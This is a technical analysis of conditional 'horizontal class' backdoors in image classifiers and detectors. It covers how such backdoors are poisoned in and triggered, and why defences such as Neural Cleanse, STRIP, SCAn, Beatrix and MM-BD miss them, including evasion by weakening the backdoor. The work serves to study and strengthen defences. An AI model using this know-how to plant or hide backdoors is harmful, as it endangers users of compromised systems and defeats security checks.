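Zhang and colleagues tested six defences. Three are meant to weaken the backdoor. One trains the model further on clean pictures, one removes the channels that respond least to clean pictures, and one, called ABL, uses the training loss to find poisoned pictures. The other three are meant to detect pictures with the trigger. STRIP disturbs a picture and checks for unusually stable outputs, TeCo compares the effects of different kinds of image damage, and Beatrix checks for unusual internal activity.

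| | Red cars only | All cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | |
| No defence | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| Further training, 10% of clean data | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| Removing 10% of channels | 90.9% | 93.4% |
| ABL | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| **Triggered pictures detected** | | |
| STRIP | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| TeCo, most sensitive setting | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Beatrix, grouped by largest class | 5% | 1% |

The defences did badly against the conditional attack, but most did just as badly against the unconditional one. The main reason is probably that several were designed for classifiers, and the researchers had to adapt them to segmentation models, which label individual pixels. Only ABL and TeCo did noticeably worse when the attack was meant for red cars, and without a trigger-only rate it is unclear whether the condition was responsible.

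*ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) calls its segmentation attack "contextual" because the attack imitates the surroundings in which the target class usually appears. It is not conditional on a natural feature, but the work suggests that scene features would make learnable conditions, since segmentation models already rely heavily on what surrounds an object.

### Real objects and real weather

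The object detector that fails to detect a person in a blue T-shirt when it rains is the nearest thing to a physical test of an HCB. The detector was YOLO-V4, a widely used model, trained to find 20 kinds of object. T-shirts with the same pattern in other colours did not trigger the backdoor, so the detector had to learn the colour of the shirt as well as the weather.

| Test pictures, 100 of each | People missed | 95% confidence interval |
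|---|---|---|
| Trigger T-shirt, rain | 87% | 79% to 92% |
| Trigger T-shirt, no rain | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Other T-shirt, rain | 4% | 2% to 10% |

The contrast between the rows is too large to be chance, so the detector learned the combination. The success rate is lower than for traffic signs, but *TransCAB* (2022), a study of backdoors in object detectors, notes that making a detector miss an object is harder than making a model misclassify it.

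The T-shirt is a real object, but the rain may be simulated. Ma and colleagues describe only simulated rain and do not say where their rainy pictures came from.

There is good evidence that the T-shirt works as a physical trigger, but almost none that real weather works as the condition. *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), an earlier study by several of the same people, used a shirt bought at a market as the whole trigger. The researchers filmed 19 videos in real surroundings, about 11,800 frames, and tested four detectors. The attack still worked when movement, distance, angle and lighting changed, and when the fabric creased. *TransCAB* also used a T-shirt alone and made about 11,350 frames public.

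In other work on driving, weather is an obstacle to the attacker. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) uses mud spots and dirt on the lens as triggers, and warns that sunlight, shadows and rain can stop a trigger from working. The researchers trained generators to produce triggers suited to different conditions. The problem would be worse for an HCB tied to rain, because the rain it requires also makes the trigger harder to see.

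*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that predict driving video, using a delivery rider in yellow as the trigger. The researchers inserted the rider into overcast, cloudy, sunny, rainy and night-time scenes and matched the lighting and reflections to each scene, partly to keep the backdoor from becoming tied to one kind of scene. If that concern is justified, an attacker who poisons only sunny clips could accidentally make the backdoor depend on sunny weather.

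There is also some evidence that backdoors in driving models can respond to rain. The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a backdoor by Ding and colleagues that used rainy weather itself as the trigger and made a model read red lights as green.

The best physical evidence that models can learn incidental features comes from robots. *FlowHijack* (2026) attacked a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The triggers were things irrelevant to the robot's task, such as an open drawer, a marker without its cap, a white bag in the background, or a bystander in a plaid shirt. *FlowHijack* trained the model further on ten real-robot demonstrations for each of ten tasks. The backdoored models still did well at their normal tasks but consistently failed when the trigger was in view. Each feature worked without a second trigger,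 but an open drawer or a plaid shirt would meet all the requirements for the condition in an HCB.

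## What stays hidden on ordinary inputs, and from whom

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten backdoor attacks by the traces they leave in the pictures, in the model's internal activity and in its weights. Attacks that left small traces in one place often left large ones in another. How well a conditional backdoor is hidden also depends on who is looking. Ma and colleagues call an HCB stealthy when both its false activation rates are low. Those rates cover what testers and users of the model see, but the attack is much easier to spot in the training pictures, which somebody may also inspect.

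### Testing accuracy on clean pictures

A test set of ordinary pictures cannot reveal a perfect backdoor, however large the set is. The definition of an HCB requires correct answers on all pictures without the trigger, and no picture in the test set has the trigger.

Real HCBs also cause a few errors on clean pictures, because the feature alone sometimes activates the backdoor. If a share $g$ of the test pictures shows the feature, and the backdoor falsely activates on a fraction $a$ of those, accuracy falls by at most $g \times a$. When the feature was glasses and the attacker only supplied data, the model put 7.5% of untriggered faces with glasses in the target class, and clean accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 95.9%.

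The two figures are consistent if few of the faces have glasses. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports that 6.46% of CelebA's training pictures show them. At that rate, about 50 of the 777 test faces have glasses, and the backdoor makes the model classify about four of those as the target person. This lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, more than half of the measured 0.8-point drop. The rest of the drop is about two pictures and could easily be chance, since the three clean face models in the same experiments ranged in accuracy from 96.5% to 97.6%.

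The share of these faces with glasses is uncertain. Labelling errors have little effect on the estimate. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports errors in 3.0% of the checked pictures labelled as showing glasses and 0.43% of those labelled as not showing them, and correcting for both gives 6.7%. The choice of people matters more, because Ma and colleagues used the 200 celebrities with the most pictures, and glasses are concentrated in a few people. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) uses 2,346 CelebA pictures of 100 people wearing glasses, which is about 18% of all CelebA pictures showing glasses. If 10.7% of the test faces had glasses, false activations could explain the whole drop in accuracy.

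The same calculation roughly matches the measured drop in accuracy for smiles but not for open mouths. If half the test faces smile, a feature-only rate of 3.9% lowers accuracy by up to 2.0 points, and the measured drop was 2.2. If half have an open mouth, a rate of 4.7% should lower accuracy by about 2.4 points, but it fell by only 0.4. Either far fewer than half the test faces have an open mouth, or the backdoored model made less than half as many other errors as the clean one, which seems unlikely.

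Accuracy hides the glasses errors because it counts every mistake equally, regardless of who is pictured or which wrong name the model gives. A tester who sorted the mistakes by wrong name would be more likely to notice them. The glasses model made about 32 errors on the 777 faces. If each error were equally likely to produce any of 200 names, the chance of any name receiving four or more would be below 1%. Real errors cluster on people who look alike, but four wrong answers with the same name, all for people in glasses, would still be worth investigating. This method works only if the test pictures contain the feature, so a tester whose photographs of road signs were all taken on dry days would see none of the errors that occur only in rain.

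If glasses alone triggered the backdoor, it would be much easier to notice, because accuracy would fall by about 6.5 points. If smiles alone triggered it, as in the attack by Sarkar and colleagues, accuracy would fall by about half on the same test set.

### Meeting the trigger or the feature by chance

Users may activate a backdoor without knowing that it exists. Suppose one picture in 1,000 happens to contain the trigger and one in ten shows the feature. In a million pictures, an ordinary backdoor would activate on 1,000, while a perfect HCB would activate on 100 if the trigger and feature occur independently.

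They often aren't independent. The probability of meeting both is

$$P(\text{trigger and feature}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{feature} \mid \text{trigger}),$$

so what matters is how common the feature is among pictures that contain the trigger:

| Pictures with the trigger that also show the feature | Activations per million pictures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% (no correlation) | 100 |
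| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A backdoor that requires both sunglasses and rain would rarely activate by accident, because few people wear sunglasses in the rain. An umbrella would be a poor trigger for a backdoor that requires rain. People mostly open umbrellas when it rains, so the rain requirement would prevent few accidental activations.

Requiring two conditions has a similar effect in language models. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that backdoors with two-word triggers activated on 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers.

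All these HCB figures assume a perfect backdoor. The next table keeps the same frequencies, without correlation, but uses the rates Ma and colleagues measured for glasses with poisoned data.

| Picture contains | Pictures per million | Activations, perfect HCB | Activations, measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and glasses | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Trigger only | 900 | 0 | 50 |
| Glasses only | 99,900 | 0 | 7,493 |
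| Total | | 100 | 7,641 |

Almost all the accidents now come from people who wear glasses and have never seen the trigger. The total is more than seven times the 1,000 accidents of an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. At these frequencies, the condition reduces accidents only if the feature-only rate is below about 0.9%. In Ma and colleagues' main results, only the digit backdoors fall below that limit, though every feature-only rate includes some errors that a clean model would also make.

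The condition helps more when the trigger is common. If one picture in 50 contains the trigger, an ordinary backdoor activates 20,000 times per million pictures and the glasses backdoor about 10,300 times. A backdoor triggered by glasses alone would activate 100,000 times in either case.

Whether anyone reports an accidental activation of the backdoor depends on the effect of the wrong answer. If the system at an office door misidentifies an employee as the administrator, the employee still gets in, and only someone who reads the log would see the wrong name. A car that brakes because of a misread sign is harder to overlook.

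In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accidentally activate backdoors triggered by real objects. The backdoors were meant to work for only one volunteer, so that nobody else would set them off and report the problem. But the models classified other people wearing the trigger as the target person 13.9% of the time when the trigger was sunglasses and 12.5% when it was a fake beard.

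To reduce this, the researchers changed how they calculated the poisoned pictures, adding a penalty whenever the trigger moved other people towards the target class. The rates fell to 2.5% and 3.9%, and the attack worked as well as before. The penalty has the same purpose as cover samples in an HCB.

The penalty did not stop similar objects from activating the backdoor. When the chosen volunteer wore other fake beards, the backdoor activated 50.8% of the time without the penalty and 49.7% with it. For sunglasses, the figure was below 1%. An attacker who uses a real object therefore has to consider how often people wear anything like it, which may be much more often than they wear the object itself.

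### Looking through the training data

A victim who trains the model can also inspect the images, and the basic HCB is vulnerable to this because each dirty sample has a visible white square and a wrong label. The dirty samples are also concentrated in one class, since they all carry the same label. The following estimates use the poisoning rates from Ma and colleagues' experiments and assume a target class of average size.

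| Dataset and poisoning rate | Dirty samples | Genuine pictures in the target class | Dirty share of that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 15% | 395 | 26 | 94% |
| Traffic signs, 12% | 2,353 | 912 | 72% |
| Traffic signs, 4% | 784 | 912 | 46% |
| Traffic signs, 1% | 196 | 912 | 18% |
| MNIST, 15% | 4,500 | 6,000 | 43% |

In the face dataset, the target person would have about 420 pictures, while each other person would have about 26. Nearly all of the 420 would show other people with a white square. A victim could notice the imbalance by counting labels, without opening any pictures.

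Random checks also work. If a share $d$ of the training set consists of dirty samples, an inspector who looks at $n$ random pictures sees at least one with probability $1-(1-d)^n$. A 95% chance requires about 40 pictures at a poisoning rate of 15%, 150 at 4%, and 600 at 1%. The inspector also has to notice that the label is wrong. This is easy when a stop sign is labelled as a speed limit, but an inspector who doesn't know the 200 people may not realise that a name is wrong.

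Cover samples have correct labels, so someone who checks only labels will accept them. But they still show the square, so adding as many cover samples as dirty ones doubles the number of pictures with the square. The fainter-trigger method from *CASSOCK* does not solve this, because the square on cover samples stays opaque. However, an inspector who finds the square on many correctly labelled pictures might take it for a watermark or a camera fault.

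An everyday object used as the trigger would make cover samples look normal. An inspector would have no reason to remove a photograph of an unsmiling employee in sunglasses labelled with the right name. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, showed that real objects can work as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, and sunglasses activated the backdoor on 94% to 100% of pictures, depending on the network. But the attacker had poisoned 25% of the training data, and the poisoned pictures still had wrong labels.

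### Poisoning with correct labels

Ma and colleagues reply that an attacker could add clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned picture appears to match its label. They suggest exploiting the step that shrinks pictures to the size the model accepts. An attacker can alter a large picture so that it shows the target person at full size but becomes a dirty sample when shrunk. Ma and colleagues did not test this, and no one else appears to have published a demonstration of a clean-label HCB. An inspector could defeat this version by looking at the pictures after shrinking.

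Half of the HCB's poisoned pictures, the cover samples, already have correct labels. It is harder to make the dirty samples work with correct labels. If the attacker simply adds the trigger to smiling pictures of the administrator, the model can already predict the label from the face, so it may learn little about the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes this as competition between the trigger and the normal features of the target class, and notes that many effective clean-label attacks therefore need optimisation tailored to the attack.

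In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, the attacker adds faint noise to correctly labelled pictures of the target person, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. None of these pictures contains the trigger object. In the most effective version, the attacker computes the noise so that training on these pictures changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled pictures of the attacker wearing the trigger. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by putting on the real object.

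The researchers tested this on 100 people and fully retrained a network that already recognised faces. With 30 poisoned pictures, 0.29% of the training set, the sunglasses worked 99.1% of the time, against 99.5% for mislabelled photographs of the real sunglasses. With 26 pictures, a fake beard worked every time. In a harder test, a tennis ball meant to make the model classify a cat as a koala worked 75.3% of the time with 27 clean-label pictures and 73.0% with mislabelled ones. In these tests, the attack worked about as well with correct labels as with wrong ones.

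The attacker needed to know which type of network the victim used, because noise computed for one type worked at most 2.4% of the time on any other. Computing it for four types at once raised success to between 87% and 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. Software can also still catch poisoned pictures that a human inspector would miss. In a test by Dao and colleagues, one automatic filter removed 97% of the poisoned pictures, though it also discarded a fifth of the clean ones.

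The changes to the pictures can also be noticeable. Tajalli and colleagues rate the clean-label attacks they tested as leaving large traces in the pictures and small ones in the weights. In one of these attacks, Narcissus, the changes to the training pictures were smaller than the trigger used later, so a person would see less when inspecting the training data than when looking at a picture with the trigger.

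These methods could probably be adapted to an HCB. The attacker would compute the noise from pictures of many smiling people in sunglasses and use a penalty like that of Dao and colleagues for people who don't smile. But the model would have to learn a rule from the noise that holds for every class, whereas the published attack needed to work for only one. Zhu and colleagues' purple-hair attack combines correct labels with a natural attribute, but the attribute alone is the trigger.

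### Triggers that appear only under certain light

A physical trigger may also be visible to people at the scene. A white square on a road sign stays there in dry weather, when the HCB is inactive, and a passer-by may remove it. Wu, Liu and colleagues avoid this in *FRBAT* by using transparent fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light and glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker switches the lamp on only for the attack.

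They first tested simulated glowing patches on pictures of German, Belgian and Chinese traffic signs. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on about 97% of pictures in each collection, averaged over four networks. They then painted a real sign and lit it with a 120-watt lamp. By day, the attack worked in 90% to 100% of trials at one and two metres, but at three metres the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night, it worked in at least 90% of trials up to three metres and in 50% to 100% at four, depending on the angle. A moving car would normally have to recognise the sign from much farther away.

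The lamp is not a condition in the HCB sense, because it makes the trigger visible and the backdoor then works without any natural feature. The ink hides the trigger until the attack, whereas an HCB trigger stays visible but has no effect on most pictures. An attacker could in principle use both, so that the sign looks normal and the glowing patch works only in the rain, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. The ink does not hide the attack from someone who checks the training data, because the poisoned pictures show a green patch and have the wrong label.

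## Why defences that compare whole classes miss the backdoor

Ma and colleagues tested the horizontal class backdoor (HCB) against eleven defences and report that none was robust. They deliberately kept to the plain white square, so that nobody could blame the failures on an exotic trigger. Their explanation is about classes:

1. Many defences assume that a trigger sends every picture from an affected class to the target class.
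2. The trigger of an HCB sends only those pictures that show the innocuous feature.
3. The statistics that these defences compute for each class therefore look normal, and the defences find nothing.

The second step is true by definition, but the first is less secure because the eleven defences do not share one assumption. Some look for a trigger that works on nearly all pictures, and an HCB clearly has no such small trigger. Others look for a class whose training pictures fall into two groups. An HCB still produces such a class, because the target class contains both genuine pictures of the administrator and dirty samples showing other people. Ma and colleagues write that two of the defences, MNTD and MM-BD, should by design work on any type of backdoor. How well the argument explains a defence's failure therefore depends on how that defence works.

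### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a normal model classify every sign as a speed limit takes changes to a large part of each picture, but in a backdoored model a few pixels are enough. The defender has the finished model and some clean pictures, and treats each class $y$ in turn as a possible target. For that class, a program searches for a mask $m$, which sets the pixels to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets their new colours, by minimising

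$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x, m, \Delta)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,|m| ,$$

where $A(x, m, \Delta)$ is picture $x$ with the pattern pasted in through the mask. The first term rewards patterns that move pictures into class $y$, and the second rewards small masks. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern moves more than 99% of the clean pictures.

The search gives one mask size $s_y$ for each class. The defender then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask, using the median size $\tilde{s}$ and the median distance from it, called the MAD:

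$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_y - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

The defence flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 20. The defence would flag a class with a 15-pixel mask, which has an index of 2.9, but not one with a 55-pixel mask, which has an index of 1.5.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six models with ordinary backdoors. All six scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. For traffic signs, where the real trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same place.

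Ma and colleagues ran the search on HCB models for traffic signs with rain and faces with glasses. They trained five models for each task in each scenario and repeated the search 20 times per model. The average index was 1.55 to 1.62 for signs and 1.67 to 1.72 for faces, and no run raised the alarm. The reconstructed patterns resembled the white square in neither shape nor position. (The paper's appendix gives the alarm rule the wrong way round, with low scores counting as infected, but the results follow the correct rule.)

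The square on its own switches only about 1% of dry pictures to the target class, so it cannot reach the 99% goal on a mixture of dry and rainy ones. The program has to find a pattern that also imitates rain, or one that forces the target class without using the backdoor. Either pattern is likely to be large, so the target class's mask ends up similar in size to those of the other classes.

Neural Cleanse also fails against source-specific backdoors, even though their trigger works on nearly every picture of an affected class. *Demon in the Variant* reports a test on 1,376 traffic-sign models with such backdoors. Neural Cleanse marked the true target class in 89 of them, or 6.5%, and wrongly marked 3,096 other classes. It fails because it assumes that one trigger works on all classes, which is a stronger assumption than the one in Ma and colleagues' argument.

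Wang and colleagues expected this weakness and proposed running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. In a small test on handwritten digits, this pairwise search found a backdoor limited to one pair. An HCB should still defeat it, because the pictures in any one source class include both rainy and dry ones. That would distinguish an HCB from a source-specific backdoor, but Ma and colleagues did not run the pairwise search.

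Trigger size is another possible explanation. Neural Cleanse also misses ordinary backdoors when the trigger is big enough. On traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working once the trigger, a white square, grew beyond 14 by 14. Rain covers the whole picture, so if rain counts as part of the trigger, this known weakness explains the result without involving classes. Running the search on rainy pictures alone would be informative, since the small square should then stand out as usual.

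### STRIP: blending the input with other pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) screens pictures one by one while the model is in use. It relies on the fact that an ordinary trigger overrides everything else in a picture. The defender makes many copies of the incoming picture, for instance 100, and lays a different clean picture over each. The model's answers vary across these blends if the incoming picture is clean, but if it carries a trigger, the model confidently gives the target class for almost every blend.

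The defender measures this with the average entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i} ,$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$ for blend $n$. The entropy is close to zero when the model is sure of its answer for every blend. To set the alarm threshold, the defender computes $H$ for clean pictures and accepts that a small share of them, such as 1%, will fall below it.

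Against an ordinary trigger on traffic signs, Gao and colleagues missed none of the triggered pictures, even with a threshold that rejected only 0.5% of clean ones. The HCB results are very different:

| Triggered pictures that STRIP missed | 1% of clean pictures rejected | 5% of clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, attacker supplies data | 100% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, attacker controls training | 100% | 100% |
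| Faces, attacker supplies data | 79.3% | 67.1% |
| Faces, attacker controls training | 76.0% | 62.9% |

Ma and colleagues explain that the trigger no longer dominates the model's answer. Laying a dry picture over a rainy one fades the rain, which can stop the backdoor from activating. When that happens, the model's answers vary as they would for a clean picture.

On traffic signs, STRIP did worse than chance. Rejecting 5% of pictures at random would catch 5% of the triggered ones, but STRIP caught 0.5% or none. On faces, it did much better than chance, catching 21% to 24% of triggered pictures while rejecting 1% of clean ones. At a 21% detection rate, an attacker who tried the office door five times would have about a 69% chance of being caught at least once if the attempts were independent. Attempts by one person probably aren't independent, but a security team would not regard STRIP's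 performance on faces as a complete failure.

Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP struggles even against a simpler attack, the source-specific backdoor, which Gao and colleagues excluded from the threats they aimed to stop. In the traffic-sign tests in *Demon in the Variant*, STRIP had to reject 1.8% of clean pictures to catch 95% of triggered ones when the backdoor was ordinary, and 75.4% when it was source-specific. Blending only with pictures from the source class preserves more of what the backdoor needs, but STRIP still had to reject 54.2% of clean pictures. A similar trial with an HCB would blend rainy pictures only with other rainy pictures. Ma and colleagues report no such trial, although two of them, Yansong Gao and Surya Nepal, also worked on STRIP.

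### SCAn: separating identity from variation

The researchers behind *Demon in the Variant* built their own defence, SCAn, to catch source-specific backdoors. It examines the training set, so it suits a victim who collects data from others. It works on a picture's representation $r$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and treats it as a sum:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon .$$

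Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$, such as the features that make Maria recognisable, and $\varepsilon$ is variation, such as her pose or expression. *Demon in the Variant* includes a smile among its examples of variation. SCAn assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class.

The method has five steps:

1. Compute the representations of the training pictures and of a small clean set.
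2. Use the clean set to estimate how widely pictures of one class vary in each direction.
3. For each class, fit a single identity.
4. Fit two identities to the same class, assuming the same variation around both, and sort the pictures between them.
5. Test whether two identities fit much better than one.

In one dimension, with variation of width $\sigma$, the improvement is

$$J = \sum_i \frac{(r_i - \mu)^2 - (r_i - \mu_{j(i)})^2}{\sigma^2} ,$$

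where $\mu$ is the single identity and $\mu_{j(i)}$ is whichever of the two identities picture $i$ belongs to. SCAn compares $J$ across classes and flags a class whose standardised score exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Suppose the administrator's class contains ten genuine pictures at 0 and ten dirty samples at 4. The single identity lies at 2, so every picture is 2 away from it, and $J = 20 \times 4/\sigma^2$. This is 80 when $\sigma = 1$ but only 5 when $\sigma = 4$, so the same gap produces a much smaller $J$ in a direction where normal pictures vary a lot.

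Ma and colleagues argue that an HCB evades detection in this way. If the condition is an open mouth, SCAn treats open mouths as normal variation and discounts the difference they make. This can be only part of the explanation, because dirty samples also carry a white square and show other people, and SCAn can't learn to expect the squares from a clean set that has none. To the extent that the model represents the square separately, the two groups should remain distinguishable.

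The results also suggest that the backdoor is only partly hidden from SCAn. Ma and colleagues poisoned 100 datasets for each task and ran the test five times. SCAn missed 90.3% of the poisoned digit datasets, 62.2% of the traffic-sign datasets and 71.8% of the face datasets. Ma and colleagues did not test SCAn on incoming pictures, because it needs about 50 attack pictures before it can reliably recognise more.

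This is still a large decline. *Demon in the Variant* reports that SCAn caught 95% of infected classes against source-specific backdoors on traffic signs, with false alarms on 0.15% of the others. Those attacks also used cover samples, so the presence of cover samples alone cannot explain the decline.

However, SCAn's failure could come from how the attacker spreads the cover samples rather than from the rain. The source-specific attacks in the comparison tests on traffic signs took cover samples from only two classes, while an HCB puts them wherever the feature is absent, which can mean every class. If the square shifts their representations even slightly, most classes will contain two groups, and the target class will stand out less. It is also unclear how often SCAn flagged clean datasets in this set-up, and the 38% it caught means much less if it flagged clean ones nearly as often.

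### Beatrix: looking for unusual correlations

Beatrix is the work of another group, led by Wanlun Ma, while Hua Ma led the HCB study. It uses the activity in a layer of the network. The layer has many channels, each of which produces a map showing where in the picture it responds to some learned pattern. If $v$ is a table with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

$$G = v\,v^{\mathsf T} .$$

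The matrix entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from activity raised to higher powers, usually up to the fourth, to give strong responses more weight.

The defender starts with clean pictures of each class, typically 30 per class. For each entry of the matrices, Beatrix computes the median and the MAD, and treats anything within ten MADs of the median as normal. A new picture's deviation is the average amount by which its entries fall outside the normal ranges of its predicted class. Beatrix flags the picture if its deviation is greater than that of, for example, 95% of clean pictures. To find an infected class, Beatrix splits the pictures in each class into a normal group and a deviant group, then tests whether the two groups follow different distributions.

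None of these steps requires a trigger that works on every picture of a class. Wanlun Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for dynamic backdoors, in which each pattern works on only one picture. Such backdoors break the whole-class assumption more severely than an HCB does, yet Beatrix found 95.3% of the infected classes on traffic signs. Hua Ma's group calls Beatrix "a class-dependent defense", but it is class-dependent only in that it has separate normal ranges for each class.

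Yet Beatrix did poorly against the HCB. On traffic signs, with the usual 30 clean pictures per class, it failed to identify the infected class in 82% of runs when the attacker supplied data. When the attacker controlled the training, it missed 71.4% of triggered pictures. Wanlun Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix found 97.7% of infected classes and 99.8% of triggered pictures against ordinary backdoors on the same dataset.

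One possible reason is how Beatrix sets its threshold. Suppose a tenth of the clean pictures show rain. A minority this small barely changes the median and the MAD, so the normal ranges fit dry pictures, and rainy ones tend to fall outside them. If the rainy tenth have the largest deviations, the 95% threshold lies in the middle of that group. To be flagged, an attack picture then has to deviate more than a typical rainy picture, even though it is just a rainy picture with a small square added. This explanation is speculative, but a defender could test it by setting separate thresholds for rainy and dry pictures.

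The face results are hard to interpret. Beatrix flagged the infected class in every face model poisoned through the data. Ma and colleagues discount this success because they had only five clean pictures per person, fewer than the eight they cite as the minimum, and they note that severe errors accompanied it. Yet they count it against Beatrix that it missed 93.8% of triggered faces in the other scenario, where they used the same five pictures. If five pictures are too few, neither result is good evidence of how well Beatrix works.

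### The other seven defences

Four of the remaining defences try to weaken the backdoor or suppress its effect, and three try to detect it. One of the three detectors is from *MM-BD* (2022). It needs no clean pictures and should work however many source classes the attacker chose.

| Defence | Method | Result against the HCB |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, then trains the model further | On traffic signs, attack success fell only after the removal of almost 90% of neurons in one layer, when accuracy was already poor |
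| NAD | Trains a copy on clean pictures and makes the suspect model imitate its internal attention | On traffic signs, 91% to 93% attack success remained with all the clean data, and over 99% with 5% of it |
| MOTH | Finds small changes that turn one class into another and trains the model to resist them | Attack success fell to about 50% on faces but stayed at 95% to 97% on digits |
| Februus | Cuts out the region that most affects the answer and fills the gap with plausible background | 85% to 99.8% attack success remained |
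| ABS | Stimulates single neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from those that force one class | Failed on traffic signs and faces in both scenarios |
| MNTD | Trains hundreds of clean and backdoored models, then a classifier that tells them apart by their outputs | Misjudged 48% to 62% of models, no better than guessing |
| MM-BD | Looks for a class whose score can exceed all others by an unusually large margin | Flagged seven of ten models, then none of ten after the attacker weakened the backdoor |

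The class-based explanation fits ABS reasonably well, because ABS assumes that one or a few neurons control the backdoor for all pictures. To explain why Februus fails, Ma and colleagues show that heatmaps of the important regions look similar with and without the square. This suggests that the model does not focus on the square, so Februus cannot identify what to cut out.

### How complete the failures are

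Ma and colleagues are right that none of the eleven defences is robust, if a robust defence must catch or remove every HCB without harming the model. Their results do not support the suggestion in the paper's title that the HCB evades all of them easily.

MM-BD is the clearest exception, since it detected seven of the first ten HCB models. The three it missed had a lower attack success rate, about 92%. Ma and colleagues then trained ten new models with the success rate limited to about 90%, and MM-BD detected none of them. If the limit had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand.

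The evasion therefore seems to come from weakening the backdoor, which probably reduces the unusual margin that MM-BD looks for. Riaz and Yu showed that attackers can also weaken ordinary backdoors, which might then escape MM-BD too. The weakened backdoor still works in roughly nine of ten attempts. But an attacker who only supplies pictures cannot measure the success rate on the victim's model, and would have to guess how much poison brings it to 90%.

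MOTH also reduced attack success on faces with glasses, from 98.4% to 50.9% when the attacker had supplied data and from 97.9% to 48.6% when the attacker had controlled the training. Accuracy fell by 11 to 12 percentage points, to about 85%, which would be too low for most office entry systems. In one traffic-sign test, MOTH removed the backdoor completely, but the repaired model classified only 47.4% of clean signs correctly.

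Some of this damage may have little to do with the HCB. MOTH received 5% of the training data, which for faces is about 263 pictures of 200 people. With hardly more than one picture per person, MOTH might have harmed a clean model just as much, but Ma and colleagues did not test it on one.

The same doubt applies to Fine-Pruning. Wang and colleagues had already found that it quickly ruined the accuracy of a traffic-sign model with an ordinary backdoor. NAD's weak result with the full clean dataset is stronger evidence, though a defender with that much clean data and enough computing power could train a new model instead.

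MNTD may have failed for reasons unrelated to the HCB. Ma and colleagues themselves blame its sensitivity to training settings such as batch size and the number of passes through the data. Its classifier becomes unreliable when the tested models were trained with different settings from the models it learned from, whatever the backdoor. MNTD can work under favourable conditions, since Wanlun Ma and colleagues used it to catch 90.8% of traffic-sign models with ordinary backdoors.

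MNTD's reported error rates are also odd. Ma and colleagues tested 128 clean and 128 backdoored models and put the threshold at the median score. With half the models on each side, as many clean models should be judged backdoored as backdoored models judged clean. The two error rates should therefore be equal, but for faces they are 62.3% and 52.8%. The threshold may have come from a different set of models.

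Neural Cleanse failed on all 20 models, but with so few models, its true detection rate could still be as high as 14%. Repeating a search on the same model adds much less information than training another one.

### The missing comparison with ordinary backdoors

Ma and colleagues do not report testing any defence on the same backdoor without the innocuous feature. Beatrix is the only defence for which they report results on another backdoor in the same set-up, the composite backdoor on digits, and that backdoor differed from the HCB in several other ways. For the other defences, they rely on other researchers' results, which used different models and poisoning rates.

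Wanlun Ma and colleagues provide the most useful outside figures, because they tested several of the same defences on the same traffic signs. The last column uses the HCB results for an attacker who supplies data.

| Share caught on traffic signs | Ordinary backdoor | Different trigger for each picture | HCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 97.1% | 18.6% | 0% |
| STRIP | 86.7% | 23.0% | 0% to 0.5% |
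| SCAn | 95.9% | 44.2% | 37.8% |
| Beatrix, infected classes | 97.7% | 95.3% | 18% |

These defences are probably of some use on traffic signs, because they score highly against ordinary backdoors, although Neural Cleanse also raised many false alarms. Neural Cleanse and STRIP depend on a single dominant trigger and do badly whenever an attacker uses anything else, so we can learn little about natural features in particular from their failure against the HCB. SCAn does about as badly against the HCB as against triggers that change from picture to picture.

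Beatrix is the only defence that works against changing triggers but fails against the HCB, so its failure is the best evidence that binding a backdoor to a shared feature creates a new problem for defenders. However, the argument that defences miss the backdoor because they compare whole classes explains Beatrix's failure least well.

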